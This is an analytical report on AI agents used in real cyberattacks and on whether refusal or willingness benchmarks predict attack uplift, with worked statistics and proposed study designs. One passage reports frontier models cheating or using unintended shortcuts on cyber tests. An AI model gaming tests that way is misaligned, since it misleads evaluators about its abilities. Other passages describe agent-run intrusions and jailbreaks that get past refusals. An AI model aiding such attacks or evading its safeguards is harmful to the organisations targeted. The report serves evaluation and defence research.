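Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity, since the agents exploited familiar kinds of weakness. A separate Cairn campaign is at least a partial exception. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports Amazon's finding that agents failed for nearly a full day to break into university servers. A test with a 12-hour limit would have recorded a failure, but the agents then found a zero-day, a flaw previously unknown to defenders, in a medical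 imaging program. They went from exploring the program's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

### How investigators know that AI was involved

The company that runs a model is in the best position to know how attackers used it, because it can examine the requests. Anthropic could do this for GTG-1002. In the July case, OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that it had refused requests and disabled an account it believed was linked to the attacker. But a developer can't see the requests sent to an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

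The next best evidence comes from records that attackers expose by mistake. The DeepSeek agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed its own session logs. Amazon found an operator's prompts and the model's output in a Cairn installation that anyone could open without a password. Such records are strong evidence that an agent did the work but weaker evidence that the work succeeded, because Cairn logs each result as a fact even though the model may have misread or overstated it. Investigators also need confirmation from the victim's systems.

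Even when a victim confirms an attack, the role of AI may remain uncertain. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) describes an attack that reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack, but the assessment that the AI agents had shown unprecedented autonomy came from an executive at the security company Dream Security.

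Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an attacker who broke into a company's network for ransom and told investigators during negotiations that they had used advanced AI models and agent software designed for attacks. An extortionist has reasons to exaggerate, so this claim isn't enough evidence on its own. ITmedia's *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌* (2026) lists traces that Unit 42 considers signs of agents, including neatly structured text files and rapid switching between rejected and accepted requests. These traces are consistent with the attacker's claim, although ordinary scripts can also send requests very quickly.

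In May 2026, Google reported a criminal zero-day exploit and inferred from the style of the code that a model had probably helped to develop it. The script had tutorial-like explanations, a clean textbook format and an invented severity score. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*, the exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google didn't believe that its own model, Gemini, was involved.

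The invented score is fairly persuasive evidence that a model wrote the script, because a human author would have had little reason to add one. But the script's style doesn't show whether a model also found the flaw. A person could have found it and then asked a model for the code, which would be a much smaller contribution than finding the flaw. Google and the software's maker also disclosed the flaw before the criminals could begin their planned mass attack, so the case doesn't show how well the exploit would have worked against many real targets.

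Most malicious code contains fewer clues. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security explains that compiling code into the form a computer runs removes the comments. Tidy log messages may survive, but careful human programmers write those too. Attackers can also remove the signs on purpose. Any count of AI-written malware is therefore likely to miss many cases and may wrongly include some human-written malware.

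AI could also make it harder to tell how many groups are behind a set of attacks. Lawfare's *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* discusses a report by the security company Bitdefender on seven families of remote-access malware, all from one espionage group that used AI. Investigators often connect attacks by the similarity of their tools, so they may mistake one group for several if it can easily produce new ones.

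### Why the counts don't give a success rate

Calculating a success rate requires a count of successes and a count of attempts, and published cases rarely give a clear count of either. For example, The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that a group called Vapor Panda used AI agents against more than 200 organisations over 11 days in October 2026. CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated, told a reporter that about 140 were compromised, though it had only moderate confidence about some of them. It confirmed further activity after the break-in at nine organisations.

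| Campaign | Known targets | Reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | A few |
| DeepSeek agent and its operator | More than 460, including manual attacks | None by the agent; 3 organisations and 11 other systems by manual methods |
| Cairn, August–September 2026 | At least 19 | 10 |
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | About 140 compromised; further activity confirmed at 9 |

Vapor Panda succeeded against about 70% of its known targets or fewer than 5%, depending on the definition of success. The July case is similarly ambiguous. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026), Unit 42 listed the three organisations and the 11 other systems, but said it could confirm only three successes. The total number of attempts is also unknown, because the attacker had deleted a file listing further targets.

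The Cairn rate of 10 in 19 comes from one operator or small team that investigators happened to discover. The attackers had picked their targets and, in at least one operation, had collected passwords beforehand. Other people using the same software could have done much better or much worse.

The observed success rate of attacks can be too low or too high, depending on which attacks are discovered. Suppose that attackers use AI in 100 attacks and 30 succeed. If defenders notice 60 of the 70 failures but only 6 of the 30 successes, because successful intruders stay hidden, the observed success rate is 6 out of 66, or 9%, instead of 30%. The records of a company that responds to emergencies are biased toward successful attacks, because victims call it after a serious break-in and it sees very few attacks that failed at the first step.

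The rise in reported attacks is also hard to interpret. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time of its report. Attackers probably did use agents more, since several companies independently reported campaigns that autumn. But investigators had also learned what traces to look for, and the counts don't show how much each contributed to the rise.

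### Faster attackers and newly capable ones

Most of the detailed cases are better evidence of speed than of new ability. Vapor Panda has been breaking into organisations since 2021, and the October campaign was the first in which CrowdStrike saw it use AI-driven tools. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents could exceed 1,500. More commands don't mean proportionally more progress. The agents in Amazon's case tried over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords without success. But with agents, one operator could clearly pursue many more targets at once.

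Unit 42 estimated that the ransom attack, which took less than 10 hours, would normally have taken human operators about two weeks. No comparable team attacked the same network without AI, so the two-week figure is an expert's estimate and not a measurement. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) notes that the methods weren't especially novel.

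Speed can do a great deal of harm even if each attack becomes less likely to succeed. For an attacker with a fixed amount of time,

$$\text{expected break-ins} = \frac{\text{hours available}}{\text{hours per target}}\times P(\text{success per target})$$

Suppose a skilled attacker has 100 hours, spends 20 on each target and succeeds 40% of the time. The attacker can expect two break-ins. With an agent that needs only two hours of the attacker's attention per target and succeeds 20% of the time, the attacker can expect ten. Uplift measured as the change in success per attempt would be minus 20 percentage points, even though there would be five times as many victims. A trial that gives each participant only one target would not show this increase.

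It is harder to show that unskilled attackers have gained new abilities. News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) quotes Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's head of threat intelligence, as saying that low-skilled attackers now have "exponentially bigger and better capabilities". She spoke at a briefing on early findings from a defence service that her company sells. In the article's main case, a human attacker directed agents through a ransom attack, but the article doesn't establish what that person could have done without them.

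The attacker in Unit 42's July report clearly wasn't a novice. He described himself as a security researcher, maintained his own system for tracking new flaws, and succeeded by hand where his agent had failed. The Cairn operations are more suggestive of a novice, since almost anyone can type a domain and a goal. But the operators also customised the software, added a set of exploitation skills and gave the agents intelligence about at least one target. To show that AI had made a novice dangerous, investigators would need to identify the operator and find evidence of what that person could do before using AI, such as earlier failed attacks or requests for basic help.

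## How to check whether a willingness score predicts uplift

Willingness scores are easy to collect, so it would be convenient if they also predicted how much a model helps attackers. A test score's predictive validity is how well it predicts the outcome it stands for. Measuring this for willingness scores would require both the scores and uplift measurements for the same models on the same tasks. No published study of malicious code appears to have collected both in this way.

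### How a willingness ranking can reverse

In a hypothetical example, model A accepts 80% of requests for malicious code, but only 10% of the code it then writes works. Model B accepts 20% of requests, and 70% of its code works. Attackers in this example use the code exactly as the model returns it, and comparable attackers with ordinary tools succeed 6% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
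| Requests accepted | 80% | 20% |
| Accepted requests that lead to working code | 10% | 70% |
| All requests that lead to working code | 8% | 14% |
| Uplift over ordinary tools | 2 points | 8 points |
| At least one success in five independent tries | 34% | 53% |

By compliance rate, A looks four times as dangerous as B. By uplift, B is four times as dangerous as A.

The last row comes from

$$P(\text{at least one success in five tries}) = 1-(1-p)^5$$

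where $p$ is the share of all requests that lead to working code. For a fair comparison, attackers with ordinary tools should get five tries too. At 6% per try, 27% of them would succeed at least once, so the uplift over five tries is about 7.5 points for A and 26 for B.

The tries probably wouldn't be independent, because a model that refuses a request will often refuse it again. Suppose that each model always makes the same decision about a given request, but writes new code each time it accepts. After five tries, A would have produced working code for 33% of requests (0.8 × (1 − 0.9⁵)) and B for 20% (0.2 × (1 − 0.3⁵)), which puts A ahead again. If attackers can get past B's refusals by rewording their requests, B is probably the more dangerous model. Testers therefore have to measure the results of repeated attempts, because they can't reliably calculate them from a single attempt.

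The result also depends on the assumption that attackers use the code as returned. If a skilled programmer could repair nearly everything A wrote, A's 80% compliance rate would be a better guide to its danger than its 8% working rate.

### A validation study in order

1. Fix the outcome before testing any model. This means choosing the kind of attacker, the task, the target, the time limit, the number of attempts and the change on the target that counts as success. The researchers should also decide how small an uplift would still matter.
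2. Score the same requests for willingness, using the scaffold and safeguards that the later steps will use. Human reviewers should label some of the answers to check the LLM judge.
3. Run a random sample of the accepted outputs, with enough from each type of attack. It's also worth checking some outputs that the judge labelled as refusals, in case it missed compliance.
4. Verify the effects on the target, after confirming with a known working attack that the setup can detect success.
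5. Add a no-model baseline by randomly assigning comparable people to attempt the tasks with or without the model.
6. Test the prediction on new models and new tasks. The researchers should write down what the willingness scores predict before they measure the outcome.

A team that chooses its definition of success after seeing the results can often find one that its score seems to predict. In their Amazon study of attack plans, Gupta and colleagues avoided this by setting a threshold for "material uplift" in advance. The improvement over public tools had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones.

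The quality of the model's instructions would have been a poor proxy for uplift. Experts rated them as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the radiological plans met the uplift threshold. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the uplift result depends on experts' estimates of what would have worked. Malicious code is easier to test, because testers can safely run much of it against a replica.

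The scaffold can change the willingness score. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, Saha and colleagues found that the coding agent OpenHands accepted 15% of openly malicious requests, while SWE-Agent accepted 34%. If researchers measure willingness in one agent and working code in the other, they won't know whether the score failed to predict the outcome or the scaffold changed both.

Researchers also need to record refusals separately from failures. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang, Han and colleagues point out that AgentHarm's main score counts a failed harmful attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 models on that score, although it's one of the least capable. The score doesn't show how much of this was refusal and how much was incompetence. A better scaffold could turn many of the failures into successes but wouldn't change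 a firm refusal.

Testers have to verify how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules or used unintended shortcuts in 8% to 14% of their runs on cyber tasks. If testers count those runs as ordinary successes, they may overstate the models' ability.

Measuring the baseline is likely to be the most expensive step. The sample-size formula for human trials gives about 220 people in each group to detect Model B's rise from 6% to 14%, and about 2,550 to detect Model A's rise from 6% to 8%. A trial large enough to detect B's uplift could therefore easily miss A's, so the researchers shouldn't conclude from it that A is harmless.

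### Sampling error

Suppose testers run 100 randomly chosen outputs from accepted requests, and 27 of them work. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of accepted outputs that work is 19% to 36%. If the model accepts 61% of requests, the share of all requests that lead to working code is

$$0.61\times 0.27\approx 16\%,\quad\text{with an interval from } 0.61\times 0.19\approx 12\% \text{ to } 0.61\times 0.36\approx 22\%$$

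(JAWS-Bench also reports 61% and 27%, but its 27% is already a share of all prompts, so multiplying the two would count the refusals twice.)

This calculation treats the 61% as exact. If it came from 182 requests, it would have an interval of about 54% to 68%. Including that would widen the overall interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from running only 100 outputs. A team with money to spare would therefore narrow the overall interval more by running more code than by sending more prompts. Running 400 outputs would roughly halve its width.

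Comparing models requires even more data. Testers would need about 420 independent requests per model to distinguish an 8% working rate from a 14% one with 80% power. Ten answers to the same request don't count as ten independent requests, since they are likely to succeed or fail for the same reasons.

Many benchmark papers give readers no way to judge such uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

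### Why seven models prove little

Running more code improves the estimate for each model but doesn't add models to the sample. When testing whether the score predicts uplift, each model is roughly one data point, and models from the same developer may not be independent.

For the seven models in JAWS-Bench's empty workspace, the rank correlation between compliance and producing code that runs is about 0.6. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. Leaving out Llama 3 8B raises the correlation to 0.94, so someone who tested only the other six models would have concluded that willingness was an excellent predictor.

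Wang and colleagues had the same problem. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise harmless agent records in another benchmark, R-Judge. This looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about as many as would be expected if the two scores were unrelated.

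Even a strong correlation would only show that the score ranks models well. Developers also need to know whether it predicts the right amount of harm. A simple check is to measure the share of accepted requests that lead to running code on some models, then use it to predict the result for another model. In the empty workspace, this share averaged 55% for the five models other than the two Llamas. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 74% of requests, so the prediction is that 41% of all requests would lead to running code, but 23% did.

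The error could go the other way for a newer model. As models become more capable, more of what they agree to write is likely to work, and the jailbreak tax in Anthropic's study also shrank as capability increased. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate of zero would not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's.

Forecasting the change is difficult too. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports AISI's November 2025 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend.

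Testers should therefore re-estimate pass-through for each model generation and after any large change to the scaffold. Suppose an earlier version of Model B also accepted 20% of requests, but only 10% of the code it wrote for them worked. Its working rate would have been 2%, compared with 14% for the newer version. A report that gave only the compliance rate would show no change.

### Whether refusal is a single tendency

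A willingness score might also predict uplift poorly because it averages several different tendencies. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks that reports one overall score. Four of its datasets seemed to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, so those datasets hardly distinguished between models. The researchers analysed the fourth, HarmBench, using results from 81 models on 398 requests.

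There is good evidence that the HarmBench average combines different behaviours. When a statistical model gave each of 81 AI models a single refusal score, its lowest error in predicting answers held back for testing was 0.322 (measured by log-loss, where lower is better). Using separate scores for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. If one general tendency to refuse explained the results, the extra scores should have made little difference. The result applies to these 81 models, and it doesn't establish exactly what each additional score measures.

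A quarter of the HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, while only 67 of the 398 concern cybercrime. A model could therefore improve its average score by refusing to reproduce song lyrics while remaining just as willing to write malware. A study that tests whether the score predicts cyber uplift should at least analyze the cyber requests separately.

Scores on one willingness test seem to predict scores on another. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models between safety on AgentHarm and safety on StrongREJECT prompts with jailbreaks. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score harmful compliance, so the correlation is evidence that they measure something similar, but not that either one predicts successful attacks.

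More general reviews have reached similar conclusions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, criticises treating refusal rates as real-world outcomes and notes that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how a system behaves in practice. Both reviews give good reasons to doubt willingness scores, but neither measures how poorly such a score would predict cyber uplift.

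### When willingness is enough

A willingness score can be enough if testers have already shown that the model is capable and only want to know whether a safeguard blocks harmful requests. The comparison uses the same model and the same requests, so differences in programming skill between models can't distort it.

Saha and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on their multi-file projects. They added an instruction telling the agent to check the request and existing files for potential harm before doing anything else, and to refuse if it found any. Compliance fell by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. The compliance rate is the right measure of whether the instruction made agents refuse more often. It doesn't show how many working attacks the instruction prevented, because the requests it blocked might have been the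 ones most likely to produce broken code.

The test should also include people trying to get past the safeguard. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations, although AISI could still bypass every system it tested. For a model already known to be dangerous, the hours of expert work needed to jailbreak it are more informative than the share of plain requests it refuses.

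Willingness scores are misleading as a ranking of how dangerous different models are, as the example of A and B shows, and as proof that a model is safe. A high refusal rate doesn't measure what an attacker could do after bypassing the refusals, and with an open-weight model, the attacker may be able to remove them altogether.

A safety score may improve without any improvement in safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues cite analyses in which safety benchmark scores often rose with general capability, so a developer could present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety. The strength of this relationship depends on the test and the models. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between jailbreak resistance and general knowledge across 21 models (0.08), and a modest one across 41 (0.34).

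### The opposite mistake

It's equally wrong to infer the risk of misuse from capability alone. AISI's Zero Energy results, for example, come from models with their safeguards off, so they don't show what the public can do with those models.

Suppose a model completes 90% of attacks with its safeguards off, but the public version completes only 3%. Attackers using only ordinary tools complete 6%. For someone who steals the model and removes its safeguards, the uplift is 84 points. For someone who adds the public version to ordinary tools, the uplift is at most 3 points, and it reaches 3 only if the two methods never succeed on the same targets. The same 90% figure can therefore go with very different uplift, depending on who has access and how well the safeguards work.

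Developers can have good reason to act on capability results before anyone has measured uplift, because safeguards sometimes fail and a trial with human participants may take months. A capability result may also understate the danger because, as Help Net Security notes, a person steering the agent might do better than the agent alone.

### How developers and governments combine the two

The main safety frameworks use capability to decide which safeguards a model needs, and then test whether those safeguards are good enough. They don't try to calculate uplift from willingness and capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes these as "if-then" commitments, under which a company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under earlier versions, Anthropic also committed to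 pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment in its original form.

OpenAI has a similar system, which it revised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to add Safeguards Reports to its existing Capabilities Reports and use both to decide whether to deploy a model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It based that conclusion on its internal evaluations and experts' assessments of what the model could do, so a high refusal rate wouldn't have changed the classification.

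In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company now evaluates both models and safeguards during research, internal use and external release. A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage.

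AISI's December 2025 trends report likewise gave capability and the strength of safeguards as separate results.

This approach is sensible because it does not require assuming that willingness predicts uplift. But developers still have to judge how strong a safeguard must be to keep attackers from benefiting, and they can't determine that from a capability score or a refusal rate. The most direct check is to repeat the uplift test with the safeguards in place. After finding radiological uplift, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it with the same framework. This is the company's account of its own model, but the tests did measure uplift both before and after the change. Gupta and colleagues also expect that the thresholds will need recalibrating as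 models improve.

It's unclear how much public refusal benchmarks influence such decisions. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. Participants who worked in industry said that safety evaluations were necessary for consequential decisions, but the evaluations they described didn't include published benchmarks. If this is typical, a flawed public benchmark may harm developers' decisions less than one might fear. But outsiders then can't check whether the private tests that developers use instead are valid.

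### What a report should state

A reader can't compare two results without knowing how the testers produced them. A report on a model's harmfulness should therefore state:

- What the testers executed. They may have run the model's code, simulated its results or only read it. If they ran a sample, the report should explain how they chose it.
- What counted as success, such as a clean exit or a copied file, and how they verified it.
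- Which safeguards were on. This includes the model's own refusals and any separate classifiers, as well as whether the testers tried to bypass them.
- The scaffold, including the tools, the time limit, the token budget and any human help. Performance can also depend on how long a model reasons, so in its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows results across several levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score.
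- The number of attempts per request, and whether a success means that one attempt worked or that all of them did.
- The baseline, including who attempted the tasks without the model and what tools they had. If there was no baseline, the report shouldn't describe the result as uplift.

The report should also give the number of cases at each step, so that readers can calculate the rates and intervals themselves. For refusal labels, Young and Moody recommend using judges from several companies and publishing their level of agreement with a confidence interval.

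A short paragraph can report all of this, as in the following example about an invented model. Testers sent 800 requests to the public version, with all safeguards on and no attempts to bypass them. The model worked in a coding agent with a two-hour limit and had one attempt per request. It accepted 488 requests, or 61%. The testers ran 100 of those outputs, chosen at random, against replica targets, and 27 made a change they had specified in advance. They estimate that 12% to 22% of all requests led to working code. Programmers with a search engine but no model succeeded in 18 of 300 attempts at the same tasks, or 6%. The estimated uplift is about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 17, assuming that attackers would use the code exactly as the model returned it.
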